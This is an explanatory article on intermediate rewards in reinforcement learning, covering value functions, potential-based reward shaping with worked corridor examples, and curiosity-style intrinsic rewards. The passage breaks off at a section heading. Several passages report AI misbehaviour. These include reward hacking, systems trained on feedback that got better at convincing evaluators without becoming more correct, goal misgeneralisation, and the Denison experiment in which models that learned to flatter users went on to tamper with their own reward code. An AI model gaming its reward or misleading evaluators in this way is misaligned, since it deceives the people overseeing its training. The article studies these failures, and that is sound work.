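# Intermediate rewards that learning systems derive for themselves: intrinsic rewards, reward models and reward hacking

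## Rewards, values and the places where they can part from the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The program acts, receives a number, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought higher numbers, without anyone showing it the right move. Engineers have used the method to play board and video games, control robots and steer stratospheric balloons, and more recently in the later stages of training large language models.

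In many tasks the reward comes late or seldom. A chess program, for instance, may get no reward until the game ends. Designers therefore often use *intermediate rewards*, which supplement or replace the task's own reward to guide learning. Designers write some of these by hand, and the system computes others from its own experience or from the task's reward. All of them are proxies, so a learner that becomes very good at collecting them may still do badly at the goal they stand in for.

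### States, actions and returns

Researchers call the learning program the *agent* and everything it interacts with the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as the position of a robot in a corridor. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The reward that defines the task is the *core reward*; many papers call it the extrinsic or task reward.

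Training aims at the long run rather than at the next reward. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the attempt (the *episode*), with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from step *t* to the final step *T* as a sum that, with *r* for the reward at each step, comes to:

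$$Z_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Suppose a robot carries a cup along a corridor through positions A, B, C and D to a table. The first three moves earn 0, and the move from D to the table earns 10. With γ = 0.9, the return from A is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If the robot takes six moves instead of four, the return drops to 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90. The reward doesn't include speed, so the direct route is better only because of discounting.

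This set-up assumes the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's name for the idea that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Pignatelli and colleagues adopt it and cite a 2023 theorem by Bowling and others that gives it some support. Under mild conditions, if someone has consistent preferences between ways of behaving, maximising some reward function will match those preferences, but the designer still has to find that function.

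### Late rewards and the question of credit

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero on nearly every step. Sparse rewards cause two difficulties. The simpler one is that the agent may never find any reward. If it must get twenty two-way choices right to receive any reward, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Until it succeeds, every attempt scores zero, and the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

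The other difficulty is working out which of the preceding steps earned a reward once it arrives. Marvin Minsky raised this *credit assignment problem* in 1961, observing that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each eventual success. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that makes a series of choices between two actions, where the first choice alone determines whether the episode ends on the square that gives a reward of 1. The later choices don't affect the outcome, but a learner that strengthens everything it did in a successful episode will strengthen them too. *SpikeCredit* (2026), which proposes a neural mechanism for this problem, notes that many different step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome, so useful behaviour is hard to tell from coincidence. The paper still counts sparse reward among the field's fundamental challenges, particularly in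 tasks with long horizons.

### Value functions, and how they differ from rewards

Most reinforcement learning systems already carry a learned signal that fills in the silent steps. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows that policy:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,Z_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. A common rule compares the present estimate *V(s)* with the reward *r* that has just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state *s′*, and then moves *V(s)* some fraction α of the way towards that sum:

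$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose all the robot's estimates start at zero and α is 1. On the first trip down the corridor, only D changes, to 10, because only the move from D earns a reward. The second trip sets C to 0.9 × 10 = 9, the third sets B to 8.1, and the fourth sets A to 7.29. The estimates have spread back from the table one position per trip, and the agent now has a signal at every step. Turning back from C to B before resuming the direct route lowers the robot's expected return from 9 to 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, a difference of 1.71, although the core reward is zero for a step in either direction. Many algorithms train the policy on this kind of difference, called the *advantage* of an action.

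A value function is an intermediate signal that the system derives from the core reward. It is easy to mistake for an intermediate reward because the policy favours actions that lead to high-value states. The first practical pitfall listed in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) is confusing reward with value. An error in a value function has different consequences from an error in an intermediate reward.

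If the estimate for C somehow reached 50, the robot would head for C, move on to D, and find a reward of 0 plus a discounted estimate of 9. The update would then bring C back down to 9. Suppose instead that the designer gives a bonus of 2 for every arrival at C, to mark progress. Going straight from B to the table earns 2 + 0.9² × 10 = 10.1. Pacing between B and C forever earns 2 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.9⁴ × 2 and so on, which sums to 2/0.19, or about 10.5. With no time limit, pacing is now the best policy, and the cup never reaches the table. No later event corrects the bonus, and the value estimates rise to include it because they predict whatever reward arrives.

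That is the exact difference. A value predicts future reward, and the rewards that arrive correct it. A reward is what training pushes the policy to collect. (One family of added rewards, potential-based shaping, pays the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one, and under stated conditions it takes the profit out of such loops.)

The bonus at C is a toy case of a more general error. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix a person's terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, with instrumental goals, which are means to those ends. In a simple example they construct, even slight mixing makes the policy that maximises the mixed reward perform badly on the true reward. They built the example to isolate what makes some environments highly sensitive to this mistake, so it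 does not show that every small bonus does serious harm. The example also explains why the usefulness of reaching C belongs in a value function, and why adding it to the reward is risky.

Values also have weaknesses. The agent corrects its estimates only for the states it visits, and in large problems a neural network has to estimate values for states it has hardly seen. Poor estimates can drive the policy away from the best one. Correction also ties values to the core reward, which may differ from what the designer wanted. If the robot never reaches the table, every estimate stays at zero, which is the main reason for adding intermediate rewards despite the risk.

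### From the intended goal to the goals a policy acts on

Four things now need separate names. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not any reward expresses it. The core reward is their attempt to express it in numbers. Intermediate rewards supplement that attempt or replace it. Finally, the trained policy acts on goals of its own, in the sense that its behaviour heads reliably towards some outcomes, including in situations that training never covered. In order:

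intended goal → core reward → intermediate reward → goals the trained policy acts on

An earlier scheme from a DeepMind team, summarised by Analytics India Magazine, had three parts: an ideal specification (what the designers want), a design specification (the blueprint they actually use) and a revealed specification (the behaviour that results). The chain above, where each arrow marks a gap, splits the design specification in two because a core reward and the rewards added to it can fail separately.

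The *specification gap* is the difference between the intended goal and the core reward. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, they will hang up on customers with difficult questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often. When a system scores higher on a proxy for the intended goal through behaviour that serves the goal itself less well, researchers call this reward hacking.

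The *guidance gap* is the gap between the core reward and the intermediate reward. For example, parents who want their son to get better exam marks may pay him for each hour at his desk, only to find that he sits there for long hours and gets the same marks. This gap also explains the robot pacing around C. Its core reward was sound, but the intermediate reward added to it encouraged the pacing.

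The *learning gap* lies between the rewards and the goals that the policy ends up with. The usual demonstration is a video game, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which an agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. The reward was correct, but the policy had learned a different goal that coincided with the intended one in every training level. This failure is known as goal misgeneralisation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions a related experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to pursue keys as well as opened chests.

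Many authors count two sources of misalignment, whereas this chain has three gaps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, distinguishes specification gaming, where a flawed reward or flawed training data gives the system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes, from goal misgeneralisation. A bad intermediate reward would fall under specification gaming. One practical reason to treat it separately is that designers can measure the guidance gap. They train the agent with the added reward, then score the finished policy on the core reward alone. The specification gap has no comparable test because, by assumption, no reward expresses what is missing, so people have to judge the behaviour themselves. Both checks can miss the learning gap as long as the test situations resemble the training ones. In the original levels, for example, running to the end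 and fetching the coin earned the same score.

A habit learned from a flawed reward can also spread to situations where nobody meant to reward it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment by Denison and others on AI systems trained in environments that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Those systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to modify their reward function.

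Researchers disagree about how literally to take the word "goals" at the end of the chain. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* collects the competing definitions of misalignment. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call an agent's goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith defines misalignment as unintended behaviour that arises because of problems with a system's objectives. In the coin experiment, the agent's goals can only be inferred from its behaviour.

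### Two questions for sorting intermediate rewards

The literature uses "shaping", "intrinsic reward", "pseudo-reward" and "auxiliary reward" in overlapping ways. Two properties distinguish most cases. The first is the source of the signal's information, which can be a designer's formula, the agent's own experience, the core reward or human judgement. The second is whether the main policy optimises the signal or the signal helps learning in some other way.

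| Signal | Main source of information | Does the main policy optimise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written shaping term | Designer's formula | Yes, added to the core reward |
| Curiosity or novelty bonus | Agent's experience | Yes, usually added to the core reward |
| Derived reward (its parameters learned from the core reward) | Core reward | Yes, added to the core reward or in its place |
| Process reward (for single steps) computed from final outcomes | Core reward | Yes, when training uses it as a reward |
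| Reward model | Human or AI judgement | Yes, often in place of a core reward |
| Auxiliary task | Mostly the agent's experience | No, it trains shared features or sub-policies |

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, classifies mechanisms more finely, by nine sources of information and four relations to the core reward. A mechanism may add to the core reward, replace it, redistribute or relabel it, or leave it untouched and act elsewhere, for instance on action selection or the choice of training tasks. He presents these classes as his own, not as settled terminology. They matter because the standard theorems about harmless added rewards apply directly only when something has been added to a core reward that is still present, so a mechanism that replaces the core reward needs a separate proof.

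A signal's source determines which gap it is likely to open. A hand-written term reflects the designer's beliefs about how to do the task, and if those beliefs are wrong, it opens the guidance gap even if the core reward is good. A curiosity bonus rewards what is new to the agent, which may have little to do with the task. Rewards learned from the core reward are more likely to stay close to it, but they inherit its flaws, so they don't protect against the specification gap. People can judge behaviour directly against the intended goal, without a core reward, but their errors then affect the signal, as in the experiment with the persuasive answers.

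A flaw in a signal can do more harm if the main policy optimises that signal. A badly chosen auxiliary task may waste the network's capacity or train features that don't help the main task, but the main policy gets no reward for exploiting it. If the same quantity is added to the policy's reward, the policy can gain reward by exploiting any flaw in it. Some of the methods that Bahrpeyma reviews turn the agent's current value estimate, which is a prediction, into an added reward. Under the right conditions, adding it as a potential difference leaves the best policy unchanged, but a fixed bonus for reaching high-value states can recreate the loop at C.

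## Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

*Reward shaping* means training an agent on *R* + *F*, where *R* is the core reward and *F* is an added term, and then judging the finished policy on *R* alone. The bonus that kept the robot pacing around C was a shaping term, and it changed which policy was best. However, one family of shaping terms provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

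### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' explanation that they had not punished the agent for driving away from the goal. The agent therefore earned reward for about half of each lap and received no penalty during the rest.

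Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to the form of the added reward. Their alternative gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which the designer can choose freely. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Arriving at a state with high potential earns reward, and leaving it loses reward. The bicycle example had no such penalty for leaving. By the theorem, a policy is optimal for *R* + *F* exactly when it is optimal for *R*, whatever potentials the designer picks. This guarantee is relative to the core reward, so it addresses the guidance gap but not the specification gap.

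### Why the added rewards cancel

The proof takes a few lines. Here is the shaping reward from an agent's first three moves, discounted as in any return:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]$$

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s*₁). The same happens with *s*₂, and so on down the line, so only the two ends survive. After *T* moves,

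$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the first term vanishes because γ^*T* shrinks towards zero. If the task ends, the designer makes the term vanish by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(*s*₀), depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

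Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with positions A, B, C and Goal. It gets a core reward of 1 for reaching the Goal, and the discount is 0.9. One designer adds a bonus of 0.5 each time the agent enters B. Another uses potentials of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0 for A, B, C and Goal. The table gives the total reward for each move.

| Move | Core reward only | With bonus at B | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
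| A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| C to Goal | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

With the bonus, going straight to the Goal from A is worth 0.5 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.31. Looping between A and B forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches the Goal. With the potentials, the agent still earns a positive reward for moving from A to B, but returning to A brings a penalty that cancels it after discounting, so each lap is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. Finishing is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.81, the same as under the core reward alone, because Φ(A) is zero.

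If the designer leaves out the discount γ and adds a reward of Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), a lap yields 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05, so looping again produces a small positive reward.

Designers still build progress rewards without a matching penalty for lost progress. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) score how closely a scene matches a written goal such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open" and call this score a potential. Their reward includes a term that grows when the score rises and is zero when it falls, plus a completion bonus on every step. With the paper's default settings, a robot that hovers at the threshold score of 0.7 receives 0.25 per step, so if success ends the episode, the robot can get more reward by delaying success. Although this reward isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, the paper reports faster learning and higher success rates on simulated robot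 tasks.

### What necessity does and does not mean

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential form changes the best policy in some task. The result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* applies when the designer assumes nothing further about the task. Only the potential form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every possible task, though other bonuses may also leave it unchanged in particular tasks.

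In the corridor, a bonus of *b* for each entry to B makes looping worth *b*/0.19 and finishing worth *b* + 0.81, so finishing is better whenever *b* is below 0.19. A bonus of 0.1 therefore leaves the best policy unchanged here even though it isn't potential-based, but the designer needs to know the layout, the discount and the core reward to work this out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

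A cruder test needs less knowledge. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, analyse penalties for outcomes that a designer disfavours. If the penalty is at most *c* on any step, its total is at most *c*/(1 − γ), and training on the penalised reward can lower core value by no more than that. The best policy stays the same if each state has a single best action that beats the next one by more than *c*/(1 − γ). The same reasoning covers bonuses. In the corridor, the smallest gap is at B, where going on is worth 0.9 and turning back is worth 0.729, so only bonuses below 0.0171 pass the test. The true limit is about eleven times higher. Wu and colleagues say the condition is not a practical certificate unless the designer knows the gap and the size of the penalty.

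Their experiment used a penalty that was not potential-based, in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. With a small penalty weight, the success rate after two million steps averaged 98 per cent, against 90.5 per cent without the penalty. These averages come from three training runs per condition, and the paper treats the comparison as descriptive.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, report mixed results for shaping rewards that a language model writes as code. On a version of the same key-and-door task, with much less training, rewards that the model revised after seeing training diagnostics raised success from 2.3 to 97.6 per cent. On a task that requires crossing a gap in a strip of lava, rewards from a single call to the model lowered average success from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent, though results varied widely between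 runs. One recurring fault was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates shaping reward without completing the task. Wang and colleagues note that their rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which of two routes the agent prefers.

### Does a reward for states alone change the best policy?

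Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data*, claim that a much broader class of rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. Their method rewards the agent for being in states that resemble those an expert visited. They argue that adding this reward never changes the set of optimal policies, because it depends only on the state and not on the action. They cite the 1999 theorem in support and give a proof in an appendix.

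The first step of the proof is correct. A policy's total value is the sum of a core part and an intrinsic part, so the difference between two policies is the difference in their core values plus the difference in their intrinsic values. For the ranking to stay the same in general, the intrinsic difference has to be zero. Malomgré and Simoens conclude that the intrinsic value can't affect the ranking because it depends only on which states a policy visits. This doesn't follow, because different policies visit different states and so can have different intrinsic values. An agent's actions affect which states it visits, even if the reward formula doesn't include actions.

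An example with two paths refutes the claim. The left path gives a core reward of 1 and no bonus. The right path gives a core reward of 0 and leads to a state with a bonus of 2. Both rewards arrive at the same moment, and then the episode ends. The left path is better on the core reward alone, by 1 to 0, but the right path is better on the sum, by 2 to 1, even though the bonus depends only on the state.

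The same appendix contains a second counterexample, in which Malomgré and Simoens warn that an agent may get stuck among the early states in a row of six. The first three states each carry an intrinsic reward of 1, and the last carries an intrinsic reward of 1 and a core reward of 10. With the discount of 0.99 that they use in their experiments, staying among the early states for ever earns 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while walking to the end earns about 13.4, so an agent that stays is optimising the summed reward correctly. Even in a limited episode, staying is ahead after 15 steps.

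The paper's main text adds a condition under which part of the claim holds: the optimal solution is unchanged "if the intrinsic reward is decayed to 0". The total reward is then just the core reward, so the same would be true of any bonus. The experiments don't depend on the proof, and the method improved on core reward alone in several simulated locomotion tasks. In one of them, however, the model recognised expert-like states mainly near the start, and the agent stayed there.

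A state-only reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if every policy collects the same amount of it. This is true of a constant reward given at every step of a task that never ends. In a task that can end, the amount collected depends on how long the policy takes. Wu and colleagues note that a constant penalty per step therefore favours finishing early. A constant bonus favours delay.

### The ideal potential

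The theorem holds for any potential, including useless ones. The most useful is *V*\*, the value function of the best policy. Potential-based shaping lowers the optimal value of every action in state *s* by Φ(*s*). If Φ = *V*\*, the best action in every state then has a value of zero, and every worse action has a negative value.

In the corridor, *V*\* is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B, 1 at C and 0 at the Goal. Each step towards the Goal now earns 0 in total. Turning back from B earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and turning back from C earns −0.19. The agent can tell from the next reward alone whether a move was right, so delayed rewards are no longer a problem. Where chance affects the outcome, the same holds on average.

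In practice the potential is a guess at *V*\*, since a designer who already had *V*\* wouldn't need to train anything. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from subgoals reached. Bahrpeyma describes Laud and DeJong's analysis of why a decent guess helps. Shaping can shorten the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that carries information about it. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task.

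A badly chosen potential does less lasting damage than a badly chosen plain bonus, because later rewards correct the effect of the potential but not that of the bonus. In 2003 Wiewiora compared two learners that keep a table of action values. One receives potential-based shaping and starts its table at zero. The other receives no shaping and starts each entry at Φ(*s*). Given the same experience, they make equivalent updates, and they choose the same actions under any rule that depends only on differences between action values. A potential therefore behaves like an initial estimate of value. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to neural networks without qualification.

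### Potentials that change during training

One answer to the missing *V*\* is to learn a potential as training goes on, for instance from the agent's own value estimates. The cancellation then needs more care, because Φ(B) may have changed between the agent's arrival at B and its departure. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) solved this by dating the potentials. If Φ*ₖ* is the potential in force at step *k*, the added reward is

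$$F_k(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The same version of Φ sets both the reward added for arriving at a state and the amount subtracted for leaving it on the next step. The sum therefore still telescopes to −Φ₀(*s*₀), and the guarantee still holds under the same conditions on bounds and endings.

The agent can again gain reward by looping if the potential subtracted when it leaves a state is lower than the one used when it arrived. Suppose Φ(B) is 0.5 when the agent arrives at B, so it earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If an update then lowers Φ(B) to 0.3 and the designer uses the new value for the departure, the lap nets 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.18. The agent can repeat this gain whenever Φ(B) has recovered by its next visit.

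Bahrpeyma cautions that the guarantee's scope depends on how the potential is computed. If the potential depends only on time, the guarantee applies to the original task with time added to its state. If it depends on the agent's network weights or past data, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner, which he argues does not establish the usual claim about the original task. A potential taken from value estimates also creates a feedback loop, since the reward that trains the estimates depends on them. Researchers have analysed that loop for tables of values, but their results don't extend to the full combination of neural networks and stored experience.

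### Converting intrinsic rewards

Curiosity bonuses and other intrinsic rewards are rarely in potential-based form. Forbes and colleagues have proposed several corrections that keep the bonus but remove its effect on the best policy, and Bahrpeyma explains how they work. One of them, potential-based intrinsic motivation, sets the potential at each step to minus the intrinsic reward that the agent can still expect in the episode. The differences between successive potentials then reproduce the original bonus at each step, and a special potential at the end of the episode subtracts their total.

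In a four-step episode with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent might loop between A and B and collect a bonus of 0.5 on the first and third steps. At the start, the two bonuses are worth 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.905. On the last step the correction subtracts 0.905/0.9³, or about 1.24, which is also worth 0.905 at the start. The loop therefore adds nothing to the total return, though the agent still gets a signal along the way. The guarantee holds only if no bonus depends on later actions and the total intrinsic return does not depend on the agent's actions. The second condition is hard for a curiosity bonus to meet, because its total usually depends on where the agent goes.

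Generalized reward matching, a later method from the same group, lets the designer spread out the deductions that offset each bonus. The bonus must be fully offset by the end of the episode, after adjusting for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, offsetting a bonus of 0.5 two steps later requires subtracting 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62. In small grid worlds, uncorrected intrinsic rewards led agents to settle on inferior policies, and corrected rewards prevented this. Neither method did better than unshaped exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with long episodes and few rewards. A 2025 method from the group retained the benefit of intrinsic reward in that game. It uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever the bonus would make a worse action look as good as the best one. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.

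Lidayan and colleagues (2025) instead study *Bayes-adaptive* problems, in which the state includes what the agent knows as well as where it is. The potential can then be a function of the agent's whole history, such as the number of different positions it has visited. In the corridor, that number never falls, and it stops at four because visiting B again doesn't add to it.

They prove that when the aim is to find the best learning procedure across many tasks, a potential over this enlarged state is necessary and sufficient for the best procedure to stay best. They also prove a weaker guarantee for an agent learning a single task, provided the potential has an upper bound and never falls during training. For any margin, however small, the shaped policy's core return eventually comes within that margin of the optimum and stays there. Until then, the bonus may still steer the agent away from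 the task.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The proof depends on the final term, so it fails most easily at the end of an episode. Suppose episodes in the corridor stop after three steps, and the designer has multiplied the potentials by ten, to 0, 5, 8 and 0. Finishing is still worth 0.81. An agent that steps to B, back to A and to B again ends the episode with an added reward of 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.65, that no later step cancels. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes this gain. A learned potential won't be zero there by itself, so the programmer has to set it. If the time limit exists only for training and the real task continues, the learner should instead treat the cut-off as an interruption and keep estimating the value beyond it.

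Many systems also rescale rewards as they train, often dividing by a running measure of their spread. Dividing every reward by one fixed number is harmless, but a changing divisor is not, because it scales the reward for arriving and the penalty for leaving differently. If the divisor rises from 1 to 2 while the agent is at B, the arrival reward is 0.45 and the departure penalty is 0.25, so the lap yields a net reward of 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping term separately and, in some cases, normalising them separately.

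A related difficulty arises when the potential changes during training, because many algorithms keep past moves in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. The programmer can store each move with the potentials that applied at the time. The rewards then match the original run, but a training batch mixes many versions of the potential, and the targets for the value estimates keep changing. Recalculating the potentials before and after every move using the current version gives a valid shaping reward for that moment, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after each update. If the programmer recalculates only the potential after the move, the potentials no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which approach works best.

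The theorem compares policies by their exact returns, but real training often ends well before the agent reaches the best policy. Shaping changes which states the agent tries first and how large its early updates are, so it can change the policy that a limited training run produces. Bahrpeyma cites Gupta and colleagues (2023), who identify settings in which potential-based shaping substantially impairs performance. He also reports an experiment by Müller and Kudenko (2025), who shifted a potential function by a constant. In the idealised theory the shift does not change which policy is best, but it measurably improved the results of shaping in their deep learning systems.

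## Intrinsic motivation and auxiliary tasks

Designers who use a potential function have to guess which states are close to the goal. If they have no basis for a guess, they can instead reward the agent for exploring and hope that it finds the core reward along the way. The agent computes this *intrinsic reward* from its own experience, for instance from how often it has seen a state or how badly it predicted the next one.

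### From psychology to reward functions

Intrinsic motivation began as a term in psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci define it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence", and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) applies their definition to artificial agents. Earlier animal experiments suggested that learning doesn't need an outside reward. In 1948 Edward Tolman described rats that learned the layout of a maze with no food in it. Once food appeared, they did at least as well as rats that had been fed there from the start.

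In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward function for curiosity. His agent had a neural network that predicted what the agent would observe next, and the agent earned a reward when the prediction was wrong. In a world with any randomness, such an agent keeps returning to whatever it can't predict. In another paper that year, Schmidhuber therefore rewarded the agent for the drop in its prediction error instead. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was the first proposed solution to the *noisy television problem*, in which an agent stays in front of a screen because the images are random.

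Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez (2004) used curiosity to build skills. Their simulated playroom held a light switch, a bell, a ball, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. When a light or sound changed, the agent began to learn a sub-policy for making that event happen again. It also earned an intrinsic reward proportional to its error in predicting the event, so the reward faded as the skill improved. The core task was to make the monkey cry out, which required music, darkness and a ringing bell all at once. Agents with the intrinsic reward learned the task much sooner than agents rewarded only for the core task.

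In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan sorted intrinsic rewards into families. Knowledge-based rewards depend on what the agent can predict, and competence-based rewards depend on how well it reaches goals it sets itself. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several other classifications, including one that separates prediction error, novelty and information gain. A reward's formula is a better guide to how an agent will behave than the category the reward is placed in.

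### What each signal pays for

The simplest bonus counts visits:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The agent receives a bonus of β/√*N(s)* for visiting state *s*, where *N(s)* is the number of times it has been there and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is β on the first visit, half of that on the fourth and a tenth on the hundredth. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) reports that even a count that restarts every episode was enough for agents to solve two multi-room mazes in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. But the agent can get the same bonus by visiting irrelevant corners or pushing furniture into new arrangements.

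Plain counting fails with camera images, because hardly any image appears twice and nearly every count is 1. Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2016) replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that assigns a probability ρ to an observation, then check what probability ρ′ it assigns after seeing the observation once more:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more sighting barely changes the probability, the model has already seen many similar images. Suppose a model distinguishes four colours, starts each colour's tally at 1, and has seen red in three of ten observations. The probability it assigns to red is ρ = 4/14 now and would be ρ′ = 5/15 after one more red observation. This gives a pseudo-count of 4 and, with β = 1, a bonus of 0.5. Static on a screen can also earn this bonus if the model treats each pattern as new.

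A prediction-error reward pays for surprise. If the agent sees *x* and takes action *a*, and a network *f* predicts what comes next, then

$$r^{\text{int}} = \lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here φ condenses the next image into a shorter list of features. If the agent had to predict raw pixels instead, it would earn reward whenever it failed to predict how a leaf would flicker. Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) therefore trained φ by having a network guess which action led from one image to the next. The resulting features mostly describe things that the agent's actions affect. The prediction error usually falls as the network learns, but random events remain unpredictable, so an agent can earn reward indefinitely by watching dice roll.

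*Random network distillation* changes what the network has to predict. A network *g* starts with random weights that never change, and another network ĝ learns to reproduce its output:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat g(x_{t+1})-g(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

The copy is accurate on images like those the agent has already seen and inaccurate on others. The agent no longer has to predict what happens next, so random transitions alone don't keep the error high. The agent soon stops earning reward from a television that flips at random between a few preset images, but it may keep earning reward from one with an endless supply of new images. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) uses the same pair of televisions in its case study of curiosity.

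*Learning progress* pays for improvement, as Schmidhuber's drop in error did:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \text{error before training}-\text{error after training}$$

On pure noise the two errors are equal on average, so the reward is about zero. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests this in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells behave predictably, and the other half show a new random pattern of 200 bits at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model's mean error on the predictable half, averaged over five runs, was 7.11 with plain prediction error as the reward and 2.94 with Schmidhuber's learning-progress reward. The first figure is about the same as the 7.07 that even a perfect model would average on the random half. Learning progress still rewards an agent for memorising a long list of useless numbers, since the list is perfectly learnable. An agent that forgets the list can get the reward again by relearning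 it.

*Information gain* measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. If *q* is the belief before and *p* the belief after, summed over possible worlds *w*,

$$r^{\text{int}} = \sum_w p(w)\,\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

An agent that considers four worlds equally likely and then rules out two of them gains one bit of information. It gains nothing from tossing a coin it knows to be fair, however surprising the result. An agent can still earn the reward by answering questions irrelevant to the task, such as how many tiles each room has. Computing the reward exactly also requires a probability for every possible world, so large systems have to approximate it.

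*Empowerment* pays for control. It is the largest amount of information that a sequence of *n* actions can carry about the state in which the agent ends up:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\,s_{t+n})$$

In a world without chance, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent with eight reachable positions has an empowerment of 3 bits, and an agent stuck in a pit has 0. The reward depends on what the agent could do, so an agent earns it by standing beside a control panel even if it never does anything useful with the panel. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared empowerment with curiosity and found that agents explored better with both.

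### Hard games and a television in a maze

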